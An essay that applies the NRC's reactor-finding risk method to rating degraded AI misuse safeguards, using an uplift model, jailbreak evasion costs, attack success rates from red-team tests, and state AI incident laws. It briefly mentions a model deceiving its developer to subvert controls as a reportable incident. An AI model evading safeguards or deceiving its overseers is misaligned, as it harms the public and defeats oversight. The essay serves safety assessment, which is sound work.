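# Estimating the incremental risk of a degraded AI safeguard

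## How a reactor finding becomes a change in core-damage frequency

A safeguard on a frontier AI model is any measure that stops the model from causing or assisting serious harm, such as refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, bans on abusive accounts, and monitoring of use. Testers and auditors sometimes find that a safeguard is weaker than it should be. The incremental risk of a degraded safeguard is the extra harm we should expect because it spent some period, such as three weeks, in that state. The AI industry has no settled way of estimating this risk.

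Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regularly find safety equipment at commercial nuclear plants that would not have worked when needed. Since 2000 the NRC has used a procedure called the Significance Determination Process to rate such findings by how much they raised the chance of core damage, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail. An analyst calculates the increase with a risk model of the particular plant, and the NRC uses the result to help decide how closely to watch the operator afterwards.

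### The lapse and the broken equipment

A finding starts with a performance deficiency, the NRC's term for something the plant's operator did badly. In an example from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter that governs the process, a safety pump does not work because the operator never developed an adequate maintenance procedure. The lack of an adequate procedure is the performance deficiency, and the failed pump is the degraded condition, meaning a loss of function in equipment or a system that safety depends on.

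The inspector has to show that the deficiency was the "proximate cause" of the condition. This is a fairly low standard. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) requires only that the deficiency be a significant contributor, and staff may use reasonable judgement to identify one without waiting months for a full root-cause study. A deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding even if it breaks no regulation, and the NRC rates every finding.

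Equipment also breaks when everyone has done their job. The NRC then has a degraded condition that no deficiency caused, so there is no finding and no rating, though the agency may decide that its rules need changing. A rating therefore requires a deficiency, but its size depends on the condition, so even an inexcusable lapse will rate low if it disables a pump of little consequence.

Most findings never reach a risk model. Inspectors first screen each finding with yes-or-no questions from the NRC's *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2020). One question is whether a safety system lost its function for longer than the outage its technical specifications allow. If no answer triggers a detailed risk evaluation, the finding gets the lowest rating and the evaluation ends. Otherwise a senior reactor analyst, a specialist with years of training in these models, carries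 one out.

A coarse filter like this could screen out a serious finding. When the NRC designed it, staff tested the questions on the fourteen accident precursors of 1996, which were events and conditions that each carried a core-damage probability above one in a million. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020), the questions screened out none of the risk-significant ones. The test covered only one year of cases, and staff have not repeated it since because they judge that the questions have changed too little to warrant it.

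### What the risk model contains

The NRC keeps a probabilistic risk assessment for each plant, called a SPAR (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk) model. It lists the ways the plant could reach core damage, with a frequency for each. Event trees start with an initiating event, such as a pipe break or a loss of power from the grid, and branch on whether each safety function works or fails. Fault trees break a function's failure down into the failures of individual components, such as valves, pumps and breakers. The inputs are how often initiating events happen, components fail and operators make mistakes, which analysts take from a mixture of industry-wide and plant-specific records.

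A toy plant with invented numbers makes the mechanism visible. Suppose the plant loses outside power 0.029 times a year, or about once in 34 years. A diesel generator should then start and run the cooling pumps, and it fails to do so 1 time in 29. Behind it stands a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity and fails 1 time in 100. If both fail, the core overheats. The frequency of that accident sequence is

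0.029 × 1/29 × 1/100 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

If all other routes to core damage in the plant add another 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the plant's baseline core-damage frequency (CDF) is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one accident in 50,000 years of operation. No AI model comes with an equivalent number.

With the generator out of service, its failure probability rises from 1/29 to 1, and the sequence that depends on its failure becomes 29 times as frequent, at 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The other routes to core damage do not involve the generator, so their frequency does not change, and the degraded CDF is 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Real models repeat this calculation for a great many sequences. They must also allow for common-cause failure, in which one shared fault disables several protections together. Multiplying probabilities, as in the toy plant, assumes that this does not happen.

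The NRC checks these models in several ways. Its staff compare the results with those of the risk models that the plants' owners maintain. Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the NRC's models for the agency, has reviewed all of them against the owners' versions and typically updates ten to twelve a year. NRC staff and industry experts also reviewed one model of each main US reactor type against the professional standard. Some inputs remain uncertain, however. When the NRC set out the original method in *Significance Determination of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2000), it acknowledged that experts disagreed on how to quantify human error. Sometimes a model also has no direct way to represent what inspectors have found. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten into the head of the reactor vessel, NRC staff had to use judgement even to conclude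 that the damage affected the frequency of a coolant leak.

CDF is also a stand-in for harm to people, which is what the public cares about. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) treats it as a surrogate for an individual's risk of dying of cancer from an accident. A companion measure, the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material, stands in for the risk of prompt death. Both measures are based on a safety goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the other risks people face. With CDF, analysts don't have to model wind, evacuation and dose every time a pump fails.

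### From two frequencies to one number

The generator was not out all year. To get the effect on the year as a whole, the NRC takes a weighted average of the two risk levels. Write *f* for the fraction of the year during which the condition lasted, repair time included. Then

CDF(new) = *f* × CDF(degraded) + (1 − *f*) × CDF(baseline).

The significance of the finding is the difference between this new annual figure and the baseline. Subtract CDF(baseline) from both sides, and the baseline terms collapse into one:

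ΔCDF = *f* × [CDF(degraded) − CDF(baseline)].

The 2021 edition of the NRC's technical basis prints this formula differently. Its baseline term has the exposed fraction of the year, *f*, where it should have the remainder, 1 − *f*. This is plainly a misprint, because the sentence just above the formula describes a weighted average, and NRC staff printed that average correctly in 2000. With the toy plant's numbers and a three-day outage, the misprinted formula gives a negative ΔCDF, which would mean that a broken generator makes the reactor safer.

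Suppose the generator was out for 30 days. The difference between the two frequencies is 3 × 10⁻⁴ − 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Multiplying this by 30/365, as the correct formula requires, gives a ΔCDF of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A three-day outage gives a tenth of that, 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

The increase in risk can also be expressed as a probability. The probability of core damage during those 30 days was about 2.47 × 10⁻⁵ with the generator out, and would have been about 0.16 × 10⁻⁵ with the generator in its normal state. The difference is again 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, which the NRC calls the incremental conditional core-damage probability (ICCDP). ICCDP is a probability over a period of time and ΔCDF is a frequency per year, but their numerical values agree because core damage is so rare that frequency multiplied by time is practically the same as probability.

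The annual averaging assumes that the failure would recur if its cause were not fixed. A single 30-day generator outage does not obviously raise the plant's yearly risk permanently, but NRC originally treated such an outage as a symptom of an underlying performance problem that, left uncorrected, would produce similar outages at the same rate. ΔCDF is then the permanent increase in risk that the public would in effect be accepting if nobody fixed the problem. This interpretation is reasonable for a bad maintenance programme but fits a one-off mistake less well, though the same number is still valid as an ICCDP in that case.

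NRC analysts ran a comparable case through the models of two plants, assuming that an emergency diesel generator was out of service together with a service water pump (which supplies cooling water to other equipment) on the opposite side of the plant's duplicated safety systems. The finding could pass 10⁻⁶ in only three days. The formula implies that the two outages together raised the core-damage frequency by more than 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year while they lasted, the same order of magnitude as in the toy plant. The agency used the result to justify a rule that losing two separate safety systems for more than 24 hours always triggers a detailed evaluation.

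### Four colours, each ten times the last

The NRC converts ΔCDF into a colour. The thresholds below come from the NRC's current chapter, and the last column applies them to the toy plant's generator.

| Colour | ΔCDF per year | Significance | Generator outage that would earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 10⁻⁶ | very low | up to about 31 hours |
| White | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | low | up to about 13 days |
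| Yellow | above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | moderate | up to about 130 days |
| Red | above 10⁻⁴ | high | longer than that |

So the 30-day outage is Yellow and the three-day outage is White. For large early releases, the threshold for each colour is ten times lower.

The descriptions in the third column are new. The previous edition, the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2020), described White as "low to moderate" significance and Yellow as "substantial". The numbers have not changed, so the same condition gets the same colour as before but a milder description.

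The upper thresholds came from plant models. The NRC also tracks performance indicators, which are running statistics such as how often a safety system is unavailable. To set their limits, NRC staff worsened the parameter behind each indicator in a set of these models until CDF had risen by 10⁻⁵ and then by 10⁻⁴. Findings use the same scale so that the agency can compare them with the indicators.

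The wide bands are one way the NRC allows for uncertainty. The Yellow result of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ could be 2.3 times too high or 4.3 times too low and the colour would not change. Near a boundary, however, a small error can change the colour. A finding at 9 × 10⁻⁶ is White and one at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is Yellow, but no model of a nuclear plant can tell those two apart with any confidence. Wide bands make such borderline cases rarer but do not resolve them.

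The effect of an error on ΔCDF also depends on which part of the model it is in. Suppose the analyst has underestimated how often the toy plant loses outside power, and the true rate is twice as high. The frequency of every sequence that involves the generator doubles, whether or not the generator is available, so ΔCDF also doubles, to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. An error in the sequences that don't involve the generator leaves ΔCDF unchanged, because they contribute equally to the degraded and baseline frequencies and cancel in the subtraction. An analyst can therefore have the plant's total risk badly wrong and still rate a finding correctly, as long as the sequences that involve the broken equipment are right, including the frequency of their initiating event.

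When inputs are uncertain, the NRC tells its staff to choose the most realistic assumption at each step rather than pessimistic values throughout. They may not overestimate one factor to offset another they suspect is too low. They can, however, set a factor to its worst value to test whether it matters, provided they document the reason.

### What stays in the baseline

The inspection programme rates the increase in risk, even though the public is exposed to the total, partly because licensing and regulation are already supposed to hold a plant's ordinary risk at an acceptable level. The programme exists to judge how well the operator runs the plant, and NRC staff chose ΔCDF in 2000 because it was the measure "most reflective of licensee performance alone". If the thresholds applied to total CDF, the toy plant would be rated Yellow at 2 × 10⁻⁵ even with nothing wrong.

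The same logic determines whether the analyst may count other outages that overlap with the finding. Plants regularly take equipment out of service for maintenance and testing, and components sometimes fail at random. Suppose the steam-driven pump was out for maintenance on two of the 30 days when the generator wasn't working. The plant had neither protection on those two days, so its risk was much higher than on the other 28. The NRC leaves this extra risk out of the estimate. The baseline already includes the average time each pump spends in maintenance, so the analyst gives the steam-driven pump its usual 1-in-100 failure probability for all 30 days. The analyst treats a random failure the same way.

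NRC staff had several reasons for not counting the overlap with maintenance. Counting it would make the rating depend on timing as much as on the lapse, so two operators with the same lapse could get different colours because one happened to have scheduled maintenance that week. It would also penalize plants for doing maintenance, which everyone wants them to do. And since deficiencies often last for weeks or months, an analyst would have to reconstruct every configuration the plant had passed through.

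These are good reasons if the aim is to grade the operator, but they also mean that ΔCDF does not measure how close the plant came to an accident. The NRC has another procedure for that. When it decides whether to send a special inspection team after an event, it counts everything that was out of service at the time, whatever the cause.

### When two findings overlap

The case is harder when the second piece of missing equipment is also the operator's fault. Under the NRC's current rule, if two findings have independent causes, the analyst rates each one as though the other condition were absent, even if both existed at the same time.

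Rating findings separately can miss most of the risk. Suppose the toy plant's generator and steam-driven pump are both out for the same three days because of two unrelated lapses. Rated alone, the generator comes to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ and the pump to 8.1 × 10⁻⁶, both White. But with both out, every loss of outside power leads straight to core damage, and three days in that state adds about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is Red. The two separate figures add up to less than a twentieth of that.

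The NRC combines a plant's colours using the Action Matrix, a table that converts them into a level of oversight, and managers may depart from the table if its result looks wrong. Combining colours this way is a crude substitute for multiplying probabilities. The original version of the process accounted for combined risk more directly. In 2000, NRC staff told inspectors to assess concurrent deficiencies together, as applicable, for their total effect on CDF, while still giving each its own colour.

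If one bad maintenance procedure disabled both the generator and the pump, however, the NRC treats it as one finding with two degraded conditions and rates their combined effect. The colour can therefore depend on how the inspector describes the deficiency. "Failed to maintain the generator" and "failed to run an adequate maintenance programme" might both be true of the same plant, but in the toy example the first leads to White and the second to Red. The NRC warns its staff not to describe a deficiency so narrowly that the assessment leaves out part of the risk.

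### Rating something that happened

In the example so far, no loss of power occurred while the generator was down. The rating of such a condition covers every initiating event that could have occurred during that time, each weighted by its frequency. Sometimes, however, the deficiency itself causes the event, as when a technician throws the wrong switch and the plant loses outside power.

When an initiating event has occurred, the NRC analyst sets its frequency to 1 and the frequencies of all other initiating events to zero. The analyst treats any protective equipment that failed during the event as failed and leaves the rest at its normal failure probabilities. The model then calculates the probability that the event would have led to core damage. The analyst subtracts the baseline probability to get the incremental conditional core-damage probability (ICCDP) and compares it with the same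 colour thresholds.

An actual event has a large effect on the rating. Suppose that, for a whole year, a lapse in the toy plant's switchyard doubles the chance of losing outside power, but the power stays on. ΔCDF is 1 × 10⁻⁵, at the top of White. If the same lapse actually cuts the power once, and the generator and pump both work, the calculation gives 1/29 × 1/100, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, and the finding is Red even after the baseline is subtracted. The operator did the same thing in both cases, so the rating depends partly on luck in whether an event occurs, even though it excludes luck in the maintenance schedule.

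Events can reasonably count as evidence of risk, because a plant that has lost power through carelessness has probably been running a higher risk of losing it than the model assumed. But the NRC was wary of this at first, and in 2000 it kept the significance of events outside the process. It reasoned that the probability of core damage at the moment of an event and the rise in core-damage frequency over a period are different quantities.

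### What the colour decides

The number determines how much attention the plant gets from the NRC, but the operator must correct every finding, including Green ones. A finding that looks worse than Green goes to a panel of agency managers. The operator can present its own evidence, at a public conference or in writing, and the NRC aims to settle the colour within 255 days of identifying the issue. The final colour then goes into the Action Matrix, which may lead to extra inspections. Few plants receive them. *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026), in the trade publication RTO Insider, reported that 90 of the 95 operating US reactors were in the highest performance category for 2025.

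As part of the NRC's March 2026 overhaul of its inspection programme, commissioners approved new criteria for telling a minor deficiency from a Green finding, the lowest level on this scale. The agency expects to document fewer findings of very low significance, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC's revised chapter, which took effect on 18 May 2026, did not change how anything potentially worse than Green is evaluated.

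Although the process involves a lot of arithmetic, the NRC insists that it is "risk-informed" and not "risk-based", and defines a risk-based decision as one that rests solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment. Such decisions would rely on the models more than their uncertainties allow, according to an earlier edition of the chapter, the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2011). The panel of managers may therefore consider qualitative factors that raise or lower the risk.

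The distinction between risk-informed and risk-based is thin here. The NRC grants that its approach "might be considered" risk-based by the strict definition, but it calls the process risk-informed because the people deciding understand the assumptions that drive the number and have had the chance to challenge them. The agency publishes its reasoning, but public access to the plant-specific models has been restricted since the attacks of September 2001, so a sceptical outsider can follow an argument about the toy plant's generator more easily than one about a generator at a real plant.

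Some findings get no number. The NRC has no risk models for the pools in which plants store spent fuel, so it assesses serious findings there through a separate process, described in its *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria*. This process is meant for findings whose significance is hard to estimate with the quantitative tools, and staff who use it must still assign a colour.

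## The same quantity written for an AI safeguard

To rate a broken generator, the NRC needs a finding, a model that can estimate the plant's risk with and without the generator, and the length of the outage. An AI safeguard has a counterpart to each, but its risk model is a page of equations whose inputs are mostly expert judgement.

### Safeguards and the people who find holes in them

Developers usually combine several layers of misuse safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for an AI assistant available over the internet. The developer uses refusal training and classifier filters, and checks customers' identities so that people banned for suspicious behaviour struggle to open another account. It also pays outsiders for jailbreaks (prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards) and retrains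 the assistant and the filters on them every 24 hours.

Any of these layers can turn out weaker than the developer thought. Government testers find some of the weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions the institute's extensive evaluations of safeguards. Bug bounties, in which a company pays anyone who can break its safeguards, reveal others. A bounty hunter has a strong incentive to try hard, but learns only that the attack worked on the day they tried it. Someone has to search the developer's logs to find out how long the attack had worked and who else had used it.

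From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will also require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. Illinois is the only state whose frontier AI law requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company and sees unredacted versions of its safety documents. The audit report covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the state of its internal controls.

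The law requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if a developer commits to a filter in its framework and the filter doesn't run for three weeks, that should count as a deviation. But the auditor doesn't have to estimate how much the outage changed the risk. In the NRC's terms, the auditor would document the performance deficiency without rating the degraded condition.

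### What developers must report

A developer would have to report a weakness itself if the law treated the weakness as an incident. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and death or injury results;
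- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.

In the remaining kind, a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law defines one type of incident by an increase in risk, but the definition is narrow. The deception has to come from the model, so a jailbreak that works on every request for three weeks is not reportable if it leads to no harm. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify what counts as a material increase in that risk, what baseline to use, or how to measure the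 increase.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law have the same four definitions. Both require reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. An earlier text of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate website, counted the critical failure of any technical or administrative control as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That could have covered a badly degraded safeguard before anyone exploited it, and developers would have needed a way to show whether the risk had increased. Legislators have since repealed that text and replaced it with the four narrower definitions.

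### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model to turn the results of a safeguard test into a risk estimate. Uplift is how much access to an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm. They built the uplift model for a safety case, a structured argument that the expected harm from an AI assistant stays below some threshold. They assume the attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They define an attempt as more than two weeks of a novice's work towards large-scale harm by one particular route. The safeguards reduce risk by making that work take longer.

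| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | expected number of attempts, here per year | expert judgement |
| D | expected damage per successful attempt | expert judgement |
| T, with density f_T(t) | how much time people put into an attempt | expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | the same chance with an unprotected assistant | experts, using tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities |
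| Q | harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time to an unprotected assistant | experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | evasion cost: the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards | people paid to break the safeguards |
| p_post(t) | chance of success after time t with a protected assistant | calculation from p_pre, Q and E |

Risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. With no AI assistant it is

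R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt.

The integral weights the chance of success at each attempt length by how common attempts of that length are. Clymer and colleagues print p_pre in this equation where p_none belongs. This must be a slip, because their text defines the scenario as one in which nobody has deployed the assistant. The printed version would compare the protected assistant with an unprotected one, and since safeguards in this model can only slow people down, every assistant's uplift would be zero or less.

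For the protected assistant,

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt,

and the uplift is the difference between the two:

U(post) = R(post) − R(none).

That leaves p_post, which nobody can observe directly. Clymer and colleagues get it by stretching the curve for the unprotected assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

A novice who needs r answers from an unprotected assistant gets them in time r/Q. With safeguards, the same novice gets to the same point only after a further E(r). (Strictly, E(r) is a distribution, because some people are better at jailbreaking than others, so a full calculation would average over it.)

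Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project needs 140 answers and a novice makes 5 requests a day, so the work takes 28 days with an unprotected assistant. Getting the requests past the safeguard adds 62 days when it is intact, for a total of 90 days, but only 2 days once it has degraded, for a total of 30. A novice with no assistant would need 200 days to reach the same point. Suppose also that a project that reaches this point succeeds 1 time in 100, and that one that stops earlier always fails.

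| Situation | Days of work needed | Attempts that last that long | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Intact safeguard | 90 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Degraded safeguard | 30 | 40% | 0.4% |
| No safeguard | 28 | 44% | 0.44% |

The chance of success quadruples when the safeguard degrades, because many people who would have given up between day 30 and day 90 now finish. If nobody kept trying for more than three weeks, cutting the time needed to evade the safeguard by the same 60 days would make no difference. Estimating risk therefore requires the distribution of how long people keep trying, as well as a measurement of how long evasion takes.

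### From uplift to incremental risk

Uplift compares a protected assistant with no assistant, which is a sensible comparison for a developer deciding whether to release one. A finding concerns an assistant that is already in use, and what needs measuring is how much worse things were while its safeguard was weak. Write P_int and P_deg for the average chance of success with the intact and the degraded safeguard. Subtracting one uplift from the other gives

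U(deg) − U(int) = [R(deg) − R(none)] − [R(int) − R(none)] = R(deg) − R(int) = a × D × (P_deg − P_int).

The no-assistant term cancels, so an analyst rating a finding doesn't need to know how novices would have done without AI. The NRC's analyst could likewise ignore accident sequences that didn't involve the generator.

The result is a rate per year. Multiplying it by the exposure time, as a fraction of a year, gives the incremental risk of the finding:

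**incremental risk = attempt rate × exposure time × (P_deg − P_int) × damage per success.**

This has the same form as ΔCDF. Attempt rate times P_deg is the yearly frequency of successful attacks with the safeguard degraded, and it corresponds to the degraded core-damage frequency. Attempt rate times P_int corresponds to the baseline core-damage frequency. Damage per success (D) has no counterpart, because ΔCDF doesn't include the harm that follows core damage. An analyst who is unsure of D can also leave it out and report expected successes.

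Suppose there are 50 attempts a year that could meet the safeguard, and it is degraded for 30 days. The expected number of extra successes is

50 × 30/365 × (0.004 − 0.001) ≈ 0.012,

or about one extra success for every 80 such findings. If a success killed 100 people on average, the finding would come to 1.2 expected deaths. Over the whole year, expected successes go up from 0.05 to about 0.062.

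Rating the same 30 days by uplift gives about 0.016, which is close to the incremental risk. But 30 days with an intact safeguard would also score 0.003, so the developer would receive a finding even when nothing was wrong with the safeguard. The threshold in a safety case can instead miss a real increase in risk. In the invented example, the yearly uplift is 0.04 expected successes with the intact safeguard and 0.19 with the degraded one. If the developer's threshold were 0.2, the assistant would pass in both states, and nobody would have to record that the risk had gone up.

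### When the simple product goes wrong

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their uplift model. They say that some are false, but they think an analyst can make all of them conservative. The incremental-risk formula relies on these assumptions and one or two more.

One assumption is that the attempt rate stays the same whether the safeguard is strong or weak. This is doubtful once word of a jailbreak spreads. Suppose publicity doubles the rate from 50 to 100 attempts a year while the safeguard is weak. The attempt rate no longer factors out, and the expected number of extra successes is 30/365 × (100 × 0.004 − 50 × 0.001), or about 0.029, more than twice the estimate with a constant rate.

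The formula also treats every attempt that starts during the exposure time as though it faced the degraded safeguard throughout, and every other attempt as though it never did. In the example, the gap and the work each last 30 days, so only someone who starts on the first day can finish before the safeguard is repaired. The formula overstates the chances of people who start later. It also leaves out the help that the weakened safeguard gives people who were already partway through. These errors have opposite effects, but they may not cancel out. Clymer and colleagues address this with a simulation in which a jailbreak can appear in the middle of an attempt.

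The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who passes a working method to others would distort the result, because that changes the others' chances of success. Correlation alone would not, since expected successes add up regardless.

In the uplift model, an AI assistant affects only how long things take. Novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and extra answers don't help them. Real people might become more ambitious when answers come easily, in which case damage per success would rise along with the chance of success. The model is also a poor fit for harms that need only a handful of requests, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. Such a harm could be over before a developer had time to respond.

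The advice to be conservative needs more care for a finding than for a safety case. A safety case has to show that risk is below a threshold, so it is prudent to overestimate the risk. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want testers to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for. But a finding is the difference between the risks with the degraded and intact safeguards, so overestimating the risk with the *intact* safeguard makes the finding smaller. If expert testers get through the intact safeguard so easily that P_int looks like 0.3%, while P_deg stays at 0.4%, the estimate falls to a third of its proper size. For a finding, it is better to follow the NRC's instruction to choose the most realistic value at each step.

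### Three comparisons called marginal risk

AI companies and policy researchers usually call added risk "marginal risk". The term means a difference in risk from some baseline, but the baseline varies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

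The incremental risk of a degraded safeguard depends heavily on whether the comparison is with no model, competitors' models, or the same model with its safeguard intact. The invented assistant, with its safeguard degraded, adds 0.38 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success compared with having no model, and 0.3 points compared with the same assistant with its safeguard intact. It adds nothing compared with a rival's assistant that is equally capable and equally easy to jailbreak.

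The risk added by a degraded safeguard has to be measured against the same model with its safeguard intact, so that capability stays fixed and only the safeguard changes. A comparison with the company's previous model usually doesn't meet this condition, because the two models differ in capability as well as in safeguards.

Most of the argument has been about comparison with competitors. Williams and colleagues examined the thirteen safety frameworks that AI organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic's framework at the time allowed lower safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's had a similar provision with more conditions. The company would have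 to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and still protect its model better than the rival did.

There is a reasonable case for this. If a terrorist can already get the same help from an unprotected model, a strict filter on another model prevents little harm, and filters cost money and take time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that a fixed historical standard could put a developer at a disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed standard also doesn't adjust when threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

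But every company can make the same argument at once. Suppose two companies run equally capable assistants, both safeguards degrade as in the example, and attackers use whichever assistant is convenient. An attempt has a 0.4% chance of success as long as at least one safeguard is degraded. Each company can truthfully say that, given the other's failure, its own makes no difference. Together the two failures quadruple the risk, but under competitor-relative accounting none of the increase is attributed to either company.

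Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

The accounting also fails when each company adds a little risk, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If each new release is allowed to raise the existing risk by 5 percent, about fourteen releases can double it, though no single release looks serious.

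Even a company that accepts the argument rarely has the facts needed to apply it. Williams and colleagues point out that the argument holds only if attackers know about the rival's weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold. A company would also need to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and judging its own is already hard. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For harms such as bad health advice, a rival's carelessness doesn't justify weaker safeguards even in theory, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed.

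Comparing the degraded model with the same model intact avoids the main objection, because the standard is then the safeguard as its developer designed it, which a careless rival can't lower. If the developer's and the rival's safeguards both fail in the same month, both companies get a finding.

A rival's unprotected model can still reduce the size of a developer's finding, because P_int is the chance of success for someone who faces an intact safeguard but can use everything else in the world, including that model. If switching is easy, P_int rises towards P_deg and the finding shrinks to almost nothing. The NRC's rule for overlapping lapses suggests a solution. Its analysts rate each of two unrelated findings as though the other condition were absent, and an analyst could likewise rate one developer's finding as though every other developer's safeguards were working.

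The state laws already contain something similar. All three exclude from catastrophic risk any information that people can get in substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model" (the general-purpose kind of model behind today's chatbots). A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but can't cite another company's chatbot.

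This convention makes the estimate less accurate as a forecast. If a rival's unprotected model can be downloaded for free, the formula will overstate how many extra attacks the weakness caused. That inaccuracy seems acceptable if the purpose is to grade the developer, and the NRC accepts a similar one when it leaves overlapping maintenance out of ΔCDF.

A more serious limitation is that a poorly designed safeguard produces small findings when it degrades. If the hypothetical developer had built a weak safeguard, with a P_int of 0.39%, degradation to the same 0.4% would have rated one-thirtieth as high. The NRC can tolerate this because licensing is supposed to keep a plant's ordinary risk acceptable. AI developers largely set their own standards, and a developer that wants to match a careless rival can rewrite its safety framework so that a weaker safeguard counts as intact. California, New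 York and Illinois require large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, along with a justification. An auditor should therefore at least be able to establish which standard applied on the day the safeguard failed.

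## How much protection was lost

Incremental risk depends on the difference between an attacker's chance of success with the safeguard degraded (P_deg) and with it intact (P_int). An NRC analyst assessing a pump can start from decades of failure records, but for an AI safeguard somebody has to measure the difference. Most published tests instead measure quantities such as how often single requests get through or how long an expert needs to break a model.

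### Off, weaker or merely faulty

Nuclear risk analysts model a failure according to its severity. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's analysts, distinguishes catastrophic, degraded and incipient failures.

After a catastrophic failure, the equipment cannot work until someone repairs or replaces it. The analyst marks the component as failed, as with the generator in the toy plant. The AI equivalent is a classifier that is switched off, perhaps by a configuration error that routes requests around it. Its chance of missing a harmful request becomes 1, but P_deg stays far below 1 because refusal training and account bans are still in place and most attempts would fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

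A degraded failure leaves the equipment working but less dependable. The analyst either uses an engineering analysis to raise the equipment's failure probability or changes the success criterion in the risk model. For example, if one of three pumps delivers too little water, the analyst may change the criterion from one pump to two. A classifier that used to miss 1 in 100 harmful requests and now misses 1 in 10 has degraded in this way. Degraded failures are the hardest to rate because the new failure probability lies somewhere between the old one and 1.

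An incipient failure is a developing fault that has not yet reduced performance much. A pump that delivers 500 gallons a minute when its technical specifications require 600 violates those specifications, but if 500 is enough to prevent core damage, it isn't a failure in the risk model. If an AI safeguard's classifier is no longer retrained daily on newly reported jailbreaks, it blocks as much that evening as it did in the morning, and falls behind only as new jailbreaks appear. The NRC's analysts face a similar problem when a pump leaks oil during a short test. They extrapolate the leak to see whether the pump would run dry while the plant needed it, but new jailbreaks arrive at a much less steady rate than oil leaks.

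When analysts can't tell how severe a failure was, they tend to treat it as catastrophic, and they must state that assumption if it affects the result. A similar assumption is useful for AI safeguards. A weakened classifier should protect at least as well as no classifier, so a tester can switch the classifier off, measure what the remaining safeguards stop, and use the drop in protection as an upper limit on the loss.

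### Measuring both states

The simplest measurement is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when testers use jailbreaks. Testers run the same attacks against the intact and degraded safeguards, then subtract the first rate from the second.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a comparison of 15 models, tested Grok 4.1 Fast with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 44.83 percentage points less often with the mode on, in an otherwise identical test. By this measure, a developer who turned the mode off by mistake would lose that much protection.

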